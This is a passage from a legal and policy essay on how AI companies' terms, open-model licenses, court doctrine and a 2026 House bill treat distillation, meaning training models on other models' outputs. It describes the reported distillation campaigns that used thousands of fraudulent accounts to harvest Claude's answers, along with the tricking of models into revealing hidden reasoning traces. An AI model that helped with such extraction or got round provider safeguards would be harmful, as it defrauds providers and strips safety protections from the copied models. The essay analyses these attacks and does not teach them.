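OpenAI's agreement for businesses is more detailed. The May 2025 version allowed customers to train two kinds of model on output, even if those models competed with OpenAI. One kind sorts or classifies data, and the customer could not distribute it or offer it commercially. The other is fine-tuned by the customer through OpenAI's own services. The agreement also counts "model extraction or stealing attacks" as reverse engineering, which it prohibits. The current version is dated 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that records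 changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's separate *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, add no rule about distillation but warn that generated code may be subject to open-source licenses.

Under Anthropic's commercial terms, which took effect on 17 June 2025, customers also own their outputs, according to ConductAtlas. The terms instead restrict access to Anthropic's services, which customers may not use "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without its approval. The rest of the sentence, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, also forbids customers to support anyone else's attempt to do so. Anthropic's terms for schools contained the same main ban in July 2026.

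The difference in wording could matter for output collected before a company decides to train on it. Suppose a company uses Claude for two years to answer customers' questions, keeps the answers, and then decides to train its own chatbot on them. If the answers had come from ChatGPT, OpenAI's terms would forbid using them to develop a model that competes with OpenAI. With Claude, the company could argue that it accessed the service to help its customers and had no competing product in mind. Anthropic would presumably disagree, but the wording allows the argument.

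Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibit using the service to develop models that compete with it. As of April 2025, they also prohibited extracting or replicating any component, including "the underlying data or models". In the 2024 version, Google mentioned only the underlying models. ConductAtlas still lists both prohibitions in its 2026 summary, and the change it recorded on 3 September 2026 only replaced one Gemini model name with another (ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026)).

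### A student trained on 100,000 answers

Suppose a firm that makes accounting software writes 100,000 tax questions, has one teacher model answer them all, and trains a student model on the text. The student starts from random weights rather than another model's. The firm sells access to it as a general business assistant and publishes the weights. A second company downloads them and builds a product. The table assumes that the terms bind whoever accepts them and that the assistant competes with the hosted teachers.

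| Teacher | What the firm must do | What the second company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 or Llama 3 | Not train the student | Nothing under Meta's license |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Begin the student's name with "Llama" | Probably nothing |
| Gemma under the older terms | Pass on Google's use restrictions, a copy of the terms and a notice file | Obey the use restrictions, and pass them on if it redistributes the student |
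| Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer or DeepSeek R1 | Nothing | Nothing |
| OpenAI's models | Not train the student | Nothing under OpenAI's terms |
| Claude | Get Anthropic's approval first | Nothing under Anthropic's terms |
| Gemini | Not train the student | Nothing under Google's terms |

If the teacher is a recent Llama model, the firm could call its student "Llama Ledger". According to Meta's FAQ, a developer in nearly the same position, who generates a synthetic dataset with Llama 3.1 and trains a separate model on it, doesn't have to display "Built with Llama", because the new model may not contain or be based on Llama. The naming rule applies to people who use Llama or its outputs. It doesn't seem to apply to the second company if that company fine-tunes Llama Ledger on its own data and renames it, because the company hasn't used Llama or its outputs directly.

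The older Gemma terms place a heavier burden on both companies. The firm must make Google's use restrictions an enforceable part of its agreement with the second company, and also of its agreements with customers who only use the assistant online, because the terms count a hosted service as distribution. If Google ends the agreement over a breach, the firm must delete its student as well as its copy of Gemma. But the firm doesn't have to publish the student or let anyone modify it, so the terms pass on Google's restrictions without the freedoms that copyleft preserves.

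Google's Gemma terms may also cover a third generation of models. Their definition of "Output" includes the output of a Model Derivative, so if the second company trains a new model on the student's answers, that model might be a derivative too. Meta's naming rule would apply only to the first student.

When the teacher is an OpenAI model, much depends on whether the student competes with OpenAI. A tool that only sorts receipts into tax categories would be allowed if the firm kept it to itself. If the firm sold the tool, it would lose that exception and would have to argue that the tool doesn't compete with OpenAI. Collecting the 100,000 answers by running a script on an ordinary ChatGPT account would break the rule against automatic extraction, whatever the firm did with them.

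Downloading the weights does not, by itself, bind the second company to any promise to OpenAI. Even if the company is an OpenAI customer, the May 2025 business agreement defines a customer's output as what the service produces from that customer's own input, and excludes answers generated for other users. Read literally, the agreement's ban doesn't cover the second company's use of the firm's 100,000 answers, let alone the student model. Anthropic's terms would create a risk for the firm if it knew the second company's plans, because they forbid it to support a third party's attempt to train a competing model.

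In practice, the second company may not know which teacher the firm used. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose in a standard form which other models they used to develop their own. A firm that had trained on Gemma's output would have to pass on Google's notice, but if it didn't, nothing in the student's weights would reveal the omission, whereas a Bison parser contains a notice that identifies it as Bison output.

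### How the bans differ from Bison's condition

Bison's exception doesn't cover parser generators that copy its skeleton into their output, and the bans on competing models also target products that do the tool's own job. The Free Software Foundation can enforce its restriction through copyright because it still owns the skeleton. OpenAI assigns its rights in the output to the customer, so a competitor doesn't need a license from OpenAI to use that output, and OpenAI has to rely on the customer's promise not to use it for competing models.

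The bans also leave competitors fewer options than Bison's condition, which still lets them sell a rival generator under the GPL. Llama 2's license offers a limited equivalent by letting people use its outputs to improve Llama 2 and its derivatives. OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune its own models on output, but they do this through OpenAI's service and so remain its customers.

Gemma's older terms are closer to Bison's arrangement. Both let users do as they like with the output until they make something that performs like the original tool, and then the owner's terms apply to that product without prohibiting it. But Bison's condition applies only if the product contains copied text, so people are free to study Bison's parsers. The nearest equivalent to such study is training a model on thousands of Gemma answers, which brings the new model under Google's terms.

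Qt's exception is a better comparison for the unusual student model that has memorized its teacher's answers and reproduces them, because the exception does not cover programs whose own output contains the Qt tool's output. The comparison applies only to the reproduced answers, and only if somebody owns a copyright in them.

### How internal data differs from GCC's intermediate representation

Google's phrase "intermediate data representations" resembles the intermediate representation that GCC's exception excludes from finished output. The Gemma terms don't define the phrase, but it presumably covers the numbers a model calculates while answering a question. In both cases the owner wanted its terms to still apply when somebody takes the tool's internal data and continues the work with other software.

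Whether either text applies also depends on how a product was made, not just on what it contains. Two firms could in principle publish models with identical weights, one trained on Gemma's answers and the other on answers written by the firm's own staff, and Google's terms would apply only to the first.

GCC's exception treats internal data and finished output differently, while Gemma's terms treat them alike. Under Gemma's terms, a student model is a derivative whether it was trained on Gemma's finished answers or on its internal data. Google had a practical reason to cover both. Training on enough answers can move a student toward the same probabilities, so a clause limited to internal data would have been easy to avoid.

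Gemma's student also contains nothing comparable to GCC's library code, so Google's terms need an agreement to have any effect on it.

Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, are a more recent kind of intermediate material. They are valuable for training because a student model can imitate the steps as well as the result. When somebody runs an open-weight model, the trace is part of the output text, so the ordinary output clause applies. Some hosted services withhold the trace or show only a summary.

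OpenAI's terms for individuals and its November 2026 service terms don't mention reasoning traces. A customer who tricked a model into printing a hidden trace might violate the general bans on bypassing protective measures and on trying to discover "underlying components". Google's ban on extracting "underlying data" might also apply, though the phrase fits training data better.

Withholding a model's reasoning trace resembles the GCC developers' resistance to plugins before the 2009 exception made that resistance unnecessary. Anyone can now study GCC's intermediate representation, but a company that hides its model's reasoning keeps people from studying it as well as from using it to compete.

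## Whether bans on distillation can be enforced

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaking its terms of service by training their models on Claude's answers. It did not announce a lawsuit or claim a copyright in the answers. The lack of a lawsuit suggests that the legal grounds are weak. Over the next seven months, American officials repeated and widened the accusation, and a House committee approved a bill against foreign companies that copy American models in this way.

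### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the three companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1 percent of the total.

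Most of the requests involved coding, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning behind completed answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic said the companies had violated its terms of service and its regional restrictions, since it does not offer Claude commercially in China. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused them of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic mentioned no such law in its post. It described distillation as "a widely used and legitimate training method", which developers use to make smaller versions of their own models.

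Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other firms. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, but the American government later made the same accusation.

In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Johnson (2026) described the question of who owns the data in AI systems as "fraught" in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release of Kimi K3 had squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle.

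In September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory about distillation by Chinese companies. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models copied since at least late 2024. They wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. This claim is hard to verify, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

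*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models.

### What an AI company owns

To sue over distillation without relying on a contract, an AI company would need to own something that the student model copies, as the Free Software Foundation owns Bison's skeleton. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) examined the possible ownership claims and doubted nearly all of them. Peter Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley is the Stanford law professor who co-wrote the article on probabilistic copies.

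Because copyright requires a human author, the company has no claim to text that its model generated. If anyone owns part of an answer, it is the user, and the big developers assign any rights they have to the user. Some of what DeepSeek allegedly collected, such as a grade of 7 out of 10, would not be protected by copyright even if a person had written it.

A student model usually has its own weights, so even a strong copyright in Claude's weights would not stop someone from training on Claude's answers. Such a copyright would matter mainly to companies like Meta, which let people download their weights under a license with conditions.

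Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect model weights either. Developers choose the data and the training method, but a program sets the individual weights. The weights are also functional, and American copyright excludes systems and methods of operation.

Courts protect the machine code a compiler produces, although nobody can read it and no person chose each 1 and 0. Henderson and Lemley argue that this protection doesn't extend to model weights, because machine code comes from source code that a programmer wrote, while nobody wrote the weights in that sense. The same distinction separates compiled code from prompted code. It is persuasive for a model trained on most of the internet, but less so for a small model whose developer wrote or carefully selected every training example. Henderson and Lemley accept that such choices might justify some protection, but only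 for the selection.

They also consider a trick that would bring an AI company closer to the position of Bison's owner. The company could write some text of its own, train the model to memorize it, and claim that anyone using the model was copying that text. They doubt that any company would try this, because it would have to argue that models contain copies of their training data, as authors and publishers do in their lawsuits against AI companies. The trick would also do little to prevent distillation, since a student model that never reproduced the text would contain nothing to sue over.

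Copyright probably does protect the software that runs the model. But people who download the weights can run them with other software, and customers of a hosted service never receive the software.

### What the customer promised

Without copyright, the company has to rely on the customer's promise. American courts generally enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them. Henderson and Lemley report that courts enforce terms users must click to accept, but not terms that are merely posted on a website. Sign-in pages that mention the terms beside a button fall between these two cases. Anthropic requires people to accept its terms when they create an account, and Meta requires people to accept its terms for official downloads of Llama.

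So whoever opened the 24,000 accounts probably entered into an agreement, whatever name they gave. But Anthropic would still have to prove in court how much money it lost because of the accounts and which company was responsible. Henderson and Lemley expect damages to be hard to calculate, especially for a company that claims no ownership of the answers. When they wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over terms like these. The only enforcement they knew of was the suspension of some accounts.

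A ban on building competing models may also be invalid because of what it forbids. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids agreements not to compete. Copyright law has a similar limit. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds*, a federal appeals court found that a software license was a misuse of copyright because it barred customers from competing for 99 years. Bison's condition is much less likely to be invalid for these reasons, since it lets people build and sell a competing program under the GPL.

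### Whether copyright law overrides the promise

Contracts are a matter of state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, which lawyers call preemption. An AI company can't avoid preemption by pointing out that its model's answers have no copyright, because preemption also applies to much material that copyright leaves unprotected. If it didn't, a company could use a contract to restrict what Congress had deliberately left free.

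American courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold a database on terms that prohibited commercial use. The Seventh Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, enforced the terms. It reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright, because a contract binds only the people who made it, whereas copyright binds everyone. Under this reasoning, copyright law almost never overrides a contract.

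The Second Circuit took a different view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, did not own the lyrics but accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. The court held that copyright law preempted the claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which copyright law already governs. Henderson and Lemley call this "almost exactly the same scenario as knowledge distillation".

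Distillation is only partly like the lyrics case. Google showed its users the same lyrics, but a student model normally writes new text. A court could therefore decide that a ban on training restricts how people use a model's answers, not whether they copy them, which would make the ban less like copyright and easier to enforce. But training on the answers involves copying them first.

A third case asks a broader question, which is whether a contract obstructs the purposes of copyright law. X, the social network, sued Bright Data for collecting and selling its users' public posts. Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, ruled against X in 2024. He wrote that it was trying to "entrench its own private copyright system", and gave three reasons:

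- X had only a nonexclusive license to the posts, so it had no right to keep others from copying them.
- Its terms would have taken away the public's right to make fair use of the posts.
- They would also have locked up material that copyright leaves free, such as user names and counts of likes.

Henderson and Lemley argue that all of this applies to a ban on training competing models. They conclude that such bans are the least likely of all AI terms to be enforceable, and that rules against harmful uses, such as impersonating people, are more likely to be.

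#### The case for enforcement

The best reply is that many judges still follow *ProCD*. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe 2026) adds *Bowers v. Baystate*, in which the Federal Circuit enforced a license that prohibited reverse engineering, over a strong dissent. Alsup also said he was not ruling on a contract that two sophisticated parties had negotiated at arm's length. A bank that negotiated an agreement with OpenAI would have more trouble escaping it than someone who clicked to accept the terms. Even Henderson and Lemley accept that a court might enforce some terms against a customer who actually agreed to them.

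Their argument is also weaker against one of Anthropic's two complaints, the one about its regional restriction. They agree that a company may generally refuse to let someone use its service, and the restriction does only that. It looks much less like a copyright because it limits who may use Claude rather than what people may do with the answers. But the restriction has nothing to do with distillation, since a company in Shanghai that used Claude to write birthday cards would also break it.

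McCabe, a former corporate lawyer who negotiated AI contracts, says these terms create "contractual derivatives", which are things a model has learned that a contract makes proprietary even though they aren't derivative works under copyright law. The vendor sells access to a service, defines the customer's output narrowly, reserves all other rights and claims every improvement. It then forbids customers to train competing models on the output. McCabe considers this last term essential, because customers could otherwise use the model's answers to rebuild what it had learned. Google's older Gemma terms, which define derivatives broadly, are a particularly clear example.

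McCabe thinks judges should look harder at these terms before enforcing them, but he doesn't want courts to strike them all down. He thinks freedom of contract is a serious argument, especially for large customers. He proposes three questions. Does the contract give someone exclusive control over learning that intellectual property law leaves free? Could the customer see and value what it was giving up? And would enforcement undermine the limits of copyright?

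McCabe mostly has in mind vendors that keep what a model learns from its customers. In his example, a bank's data improves a fraud detector, which the vendor then sells to the bank's competitors. If a court applied his questions to a ban on distillation, the first and third would count against the ban. The second would help the AI company, because a sentence that forbids training competing models is easy to see and understand. His test therefore leaves more room for enforcement than Henderson and Lemley's analysis does, at least against a business that read the contract.

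### Trade secrets and computer misuse

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can treat them as a trade secret. But trade secret law lets people discover a secret by reverse engineering a product they obtained lawfully, and the company sends its model's answers to every customer. The company could argue that its terms prohibit this, but Henderson and Lemley expect that argument to face a preemption challenge again, because federal law protects this kind of reverse engineering. McCabe points out that contracts let vendors avoid limits built into trade secret law.

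Hidden reasoning traces may be a better candidate for trade secret protection, since some companies deliberately withhold them from customers. Anthropic said that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's traces, but reconstructing them from visible answers may be the kind of reverse engineering that the law allows.

Many courts once held that people violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, if they used a website in a way its owner had forbidden. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a computer don't violate the Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. An ordinary ChatGPT customer who trains a rival model on the answers is allowed to use ChatGPT, but is using it for a forbidden purpose.

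Anthropic says the Chinese companies weren't allowed to use Claude in the first place, so a prosecutor could argue that their access was unauthorized from the start. That would be a stronger case than one based only on what they did with the answers. No court has yet ruled on this argument in a case about a model. The Center for Data Innovation, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), doubts that either the law against unauthorized access or federal trade secret law would be enough against large state-backed campaigns.

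### People who never accepted the terms

Suppose a student with a ChatGPT account collects 100,000 answers and posts them online, and a startup that has never dealt with OpenAI trains a competing model on them. OpenAI might have a claim against the student, but it has no contract with the startup and no copyright in the answers.

This happens often. Henderson and Lemley note that researchers publish large collections of model outputs, and that people paid to write training data secretly use chatbots to do it. If the startup had worked with the student to break an AI company's terms, the company might be able to sue the startup. But AI companies generally let users share answers, so posting them may not break the terms. Martindale reports that direct distillation may be fairly simple to stop, but that buying other people's conversations is harder to address.

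The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek used American models to train its R1 model. If they are right, some of what R1 learned came from companies that forbid distillation. But a US developer who trains a model on R1's answers has to follow only R1's MIT license and has made no promise to those companies.

If the student had instead posted a GPL-covered file from the Linux kernel, the startup could distribute it only under the GPL, no matter how many people had passed it along before. The license's conditions apply to every copy because every copy contains the covered code.

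The GPL has this reach only because the code is copyrighted. Henderson and Lemley cite *Jacobsen v. Katzer* for the rule that copyright makes open-source conditions enforceable. If weights have no copyright, the licenses of open-weight models can't be enforced in this way. People often re-upload these models with the license changed or missing, and someone who downloaded Llama 3.1 from such a copy might not have to follow Meta's naming rule.

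An AI company can use a contract to forbid its users from learning from its model's answers, but the contract doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. Copyright applies to those people too, but it doesn't give the company the power to forbid learning.

### The charge of a double standard

AI companies say that fair use lets them train on other people's writing without permission, but they forbid their own customers to train competing models on their models' output. Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in this and add that some developers may have collected their training data in breach of other websites' terms.

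Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, makes the same charge against the American government. In a brief filed on 1 September in the authors' and newspapers' case against OpenAI, the Justice Department called training on copyrighted text "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. About a week later, the security agencies condemned Chinese companies for training on the output of American models.

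AI companies can answer that fair use is a defense to copyright infringement and doesn't entitle anyone to an account. A company can believe that anyone may train on a book they bought and still choose its own customers. The publishers are suing over copyright, whereas Anthropic complained about broken terms and false accounts. Anthropic also gave a reason unrelated to competition, warning that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons or attack computer systems.

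Courts may also be less sympathetic to a distiller's purpose. In the *Ross* case, a Delaware trial judge rejected the fair use defense of a company that had copied legal material to build a direct competitor to Thomson Reuters, and an appeals court later upheld the decision. A student model that replaces its teacher also competes with its source. But Thomson Reuters claimed a copyright in the material Ross copied, and fair use matters only if there is a copyright to infringe.

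This answer works well for the rule that excludes Chinese companies and for the complaint about fraudulent accounts. It works much less well for the ban on competing models, which also applies to honest, paying customers in California. With that ban, the company is asking a court to protect its model's output from the kind of use it makes of other people's writing. The word "theft" makes the problem worse because it suggests that the company owns output whose rights it has assigned to its customers.

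The double standard may also explain why AI companies don't sue over distillation. If a court held that copyright law overrides website terms, they would lose their bans on distillation but have less to fear from the websites they collect data from. Henderson and Lemley suspect that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would gain more than they lost. If a court instead enforced the bans, every website owner with similar terms could cite the ruling against AI companies.

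### House bill 8283

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) on 15 April, with John Moolenaar as cosponsor. Its stated purpose is to stop foreign adversaries from extracting "key technical features" of closed-source American models. According to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, the government would assess attacks on American models and publish a list of the attackers, and could then restrict exports to them and impose sanctions. According to Legisletter's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the government could name the first attackers publicly within 210 days of the bill becoming law, and the president could freeze the attackers' property in the United States.

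The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). It was not yet law in mid-November, when Hansen argued in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) that the government should pass it to give American companies more time to develop their models safely.

Members of Congress have also proposed milder measures. Johnson (2026) reported in October on a bill that would have the government write guidance on distillation attacks (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Another bill would let AI companies share information about such attacks, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides (*Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*).

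#### What the executive branch has done

The White House science office published a memorandum on foreign distillation, NSTM-4, the day after the committee vote, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The main tool for firmer action is the Entity List, a list of foreign organizations to which American companies may not export certain goods without a license. The government nearly added DeepSeek to the list for supporting China's military and intelligence services, but held back before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*. As of mid-October, the executive branch had not listed any company over distillation or adopted a comprehensive policy on it, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking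 Action*.

Restrictions on computing may do more than bans on distillation. Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects to take a year or more between major releases if it loses all access to computing abroad, The Business Times reported in late November 2026 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

#### What a statute could do that a license cannot

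Congress can penalize people who never agreed to anything. The government wouldn't have to prove that a contract existed, that an answer was copyrighted, or how much money Anthropic had lost. Preemption wouldn't be an obstacle, because the Copyright Act preempts state laws, not other federal laws. Export limits also hurt companies with no American assets for a court to seize.

The bill would still not restrict many kinds of distillation. The table applies if the final law keeps the bill's focus on foreign companies and closed-source models.

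| Who trains a competing model | Under the AI company's terms | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| An American customer of a hosted model | Breaks the ban, if a court will enforce it | Not covered |
| An American startup that found the answers online | Made no promise | Not covered |
| A Chinese company with its own accounts on a hosted American model | Breaks the ban, but is hard to sue | Risks listing, export limits and sanctions |
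| A Chinese company that bought the answers from somebody else | Made no promise | Depends on how the law defines an attack |
| A Chinese company that distills Llama 2 | Breaks Meta's ban, if a court will enforce it | Not covered, because anyone can download the model |

The definition is the most contested part. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), critics say the definition relies too heavily on whether somebody violated a company's terms of service. Terms differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could widen the reach of federal sanctions by changing its own terms. The critics would instead require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's capabilities. They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company on the list, so that it doesn't rely only on an AI company's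 claims.

Henderson and Lemley wanted legislators, not companies, to decide which uses of AI are harmful enough to forbid. A law that punishes breaches of private terms would leave much of that decision to the companies. Congress could instead prohibit fraud and large-scale extraction, which would cover the conduct Anthropic described in February without making every ban on competition enforceable under federal law.

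## Output terms and the governance of open models

A company that hosts its own model can close a customer's account, but a developer who has published a model's weights can't take them back and has to rely mostly on the license. Some developers use the license to prevent harm rather than to keep out competitors. They choose a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which lets anyone download, change and share a model but forbids a list of harmful uses.

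### How RAIL licenses pass on their restrictions

BigScience, an open research project, wrote a RAIL license for its language model BLOOM and then adapted it for other models. In the preamble to the general version, Open RAIL-M, BigScience (2022) mentions risks such as racial discrimination and the misuse of sensitive information, and explains that the restrictions let the licensor act against misuse. The Responsible AI Licenses initiative says that people who release an algorithm may have to give up control over how others use it, which can discourage researchers from sharing their work.

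Open RAIL-M forbids thirteen uses, including harassing people, impersonating them without consent, giving medical advice and helping police predict who will commit a crime. People who publish generated text or images must also make clear that a machine produced them.

Anyone who shares the model must include these restrictions as "an enforceable provision" in their agreement with the next recipient, and so must a company that only offers the model online. The company can otherwise choose its own terms, so RAIL, like the older Gemma terms, is not copyleft. For example, the company could fine-tune a RAIL-licensed model, keep the new weights secret and sell access, provided that its customers accept the thirteen restrictions.

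The licensor "claims no rights in the Output You generate using the Model", but under the same section "No use of the output can contravene any provision" of the license. A clinic that printed a leaflet of generated medical advice would therefore break the license, even though the leaflet contains nothing the licensor owns. The GPL's output rule would not restrict the clinic.

The license also covers distillation, because its definition of derivatives includes any model made by transferring patterns from "the weights, parameters, activations or output of the Model" so that the new model performs similarly. CompVis (2022) used the same definition in the license for the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Google's older Gemma terms have almost the same wording. So the clause that made models distilled from Gemma subject to Google's terms seems to have started as a way of passing on safety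 restrictions.

### The Free Software Foundation's objection

In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation declared RAIL licenses nonfree and unethical. According to a summary that wxie (2026) reposted in *RAIL*, any license that denies users their freedom is "by definition" nonfree and unethical.

The first half of that is hard to dispute. The Foundation's definition of free software begins with the freedom to run a program for any purpose, and RAIL prohibits thirteen purposes. Some readers of Slashdot's report on the announcement replied that the GPL is full of restrictions too, but its conditions apply when people distribute a program, while RAIL's apply when they use it.

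Calling RAIL licenses unethical requires more argument, and the Foundation gave two reasons. First, the licenses don't require developers to release what users need to control their own computing, such as the training inputs, training settings and source code. Second, a use restriction can keep people from using a program for the common good. The first reason is true, but it applies equally to a model under the MIT license. The second depends on the restriction. A ban on medical advice could stop a volunteer clinic from using the model, but it is hard to see what the public loses from a ban on exploiting children.

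The Foundation would rather fight injustice with public support for free tools, strong copyleft and organizations that can afford to enforce it. These measures could give people more control over the software they depend on, but they would not stop someone from using a free model to impersonate a neighbor, the kind of harm that worried BigScience.

### How common the restrictions are

Most popular open-weight models have no such restrictions. Chae and colleagues also searched their sample of Hugging Face's 500 most downloaded models for acceptable use policies, which list forbidden uses, and found them for 106 models, or 21.2 percent. The policy was part of a custom license, such as Llama's or a RAIL license, for 17.8 percent of the sample, and the other 3.4 percent were Gemma models. Another 15 percent of the sample had no explicit license.

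The count leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19.2 percent of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but the models' documentation and licenses don't mention it. Including them would raise the total to about 40 percent. Chae and colleagues had good reason to exclude them, because most Qwen models are under the Apache License, which grants broad rights that are incompatible with limits on use. Someone who downloads Qwen under that license can probably ignore the policy.

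A larger survey by McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, found a smaller share. It examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a license. It reports that 12.1 percent had licenses restricting behavior, among which it counts Llama's and Gemma's, and 61.5 percent had open source licenses. These must be shares of the licensed models, since together they make 73.6 percent, and that share of all 1.7 million would be far more than 650,000. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that the restrictive share rose from almost nothing to over 20 percent in the eighteen months after mid-2022. These figures don't show that the share is still growing, though the number of restricted models may be.

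#### Licenses that change along the way

A restriction is useful only if it reaches the people who use later versions of the model. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) traces licenses from parent models to models derived from them. The dataset had 317,133 language models, and more than half of the license labels were missing. The researchers trained software to predict the missing labels from each model's configuration file and tags.

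In the study, 34.8 percent of license patterns were incompatible based on developers' own labels alone, and 36.8 percent were incompatible once predicted labels were added. The most common conflict was a noncommercial license followed by one that allows commercial use. In about 19 percent of the conflicts, a parent with AI-specific restrictions had a descendant under an ordinary license, and in another 14 to 19 percent, a different license replaced a share-alike one.

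These are percentages of patterns, so they do not mean that a third of all models violate a license. Some developers may also have chosen "Apache" from Hugging Face's menu and put the required restrictions in a separate file. Even then, a person who downloads the model will probably read the label and never learn that a parent model had use restrictions. The study also relies on developers to declare parent models. If a developer trains a model on another model's answers and does not name the source, no record links the two, so conflicts caused by distillation are probably harder to find than these.

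### Whether a safety restriction survives distillation

Suppose a laboratory releases a model under Open RAIL-M. A firm downloads it, generates 100,000 answers and uses them to train a student model to perform like the original. The firm then shares the student model with a customer, who uses it to impersonate a politician.

The restriction still applies on paper, because the student model is a derivative and the firm must include the ban on impersonation in its agreement with the customer. The firm could then sue the customer for breaking that agreement, though it may have little reason to. The laboratory has more reason to sue, but it has no agreement with the customer, and the student contains none of its weights. If the firm had left the restrictions out, the laboratory would have a claim against the firm. A stranger who trained the student on answers found online would have made no agreement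 with the laboratory.

The politician could sue for defamation or fraud without the license if the facts supported it. To sue over the license, the politician would have to argue that the contract was meant to benefit outsiders, as the Software Freedom Conservancy did against Vizio. RAIL therefore adds less where the law already forbids a use than where a use is harmful but legal, such as posting generated articles without a label in a country that doesn't require one.

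Some of the weakness may come from the drafting. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a blog post about the license, compares RAIL's move from one project to general use with the early history of the GPL. But it questions how far the terms were meant to express ethical concern "as opposed to really going after unethical uses", and says the drafters could have done more.

Violations are also hard to detect. McDuff and colleagues, who support these licenses, say that tools for tracking compliance are "severely lacking". Software can search for copied code, but it can't easily detect how somebody uses a model on a private computer. They suggest watermarks in a model's output, fingerprints that identify a model, and public channels for complaints. Chae and colleagues also propose that platforms such as Hugging Face remove models with a record of misuse. A platform can do this without proving that anyone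 owns the weights or agreed to a contract, which makes it a more practical enforcer than most licensors, though it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

The teacher's safety training may not carry over to the student either. Chae and colleagues warn that safety properties don't automatically transfer to derived models, and recommend new tests after distillation. If the firm's 100,000 questions were all about tax, the teacher would have had no reason to refuse any of them, so the student would have seen no refusals to imitate. McDuff and colleagues expect that some developers will instead try to make their models perform badly in dangerous fields. That limit could carry over to the student even if the license terms don't, because the teacher's answers can't pass on an ability it lacks. The student might still learn it from other data.

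### What an open license has to allow

The Open Source Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. According to Hatta's *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the definition says an open source AI system must come with its weights, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers don't have to release the data, because privacy or copyright law may prevent it. The Software Freedom Conservancy objected that a similar dataset is not the original one. According to McDuff and colleagues, the definition also upholds the freedom to use a system for any purpose, which rules out RAIL.

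It is less clear whether an open license may set terms for models trained on outputs. In *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, participants considered a draft license that treated distilled models as derivatives. They checked it against the older Open Source Definition for software, which forbids discrimination against fields of endeavor (point 6) and restrictions on other software (point 9). One participant compared the clause to a graphics program's license that covered every image people made with the program, and said nobody would accept such a license as open source. Another replied that the clause covered only a new model that depends on the old one, and only when the new model's maker had accepted the license by downloading the weights.

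If the student model shares no weights with its teacher, it is a separate piece of software, so the graphics comparison is the better one. The reply explains why a court might enforce the clause as a contract, but a license can be enforceable without being open source.

### The European exemption for open models

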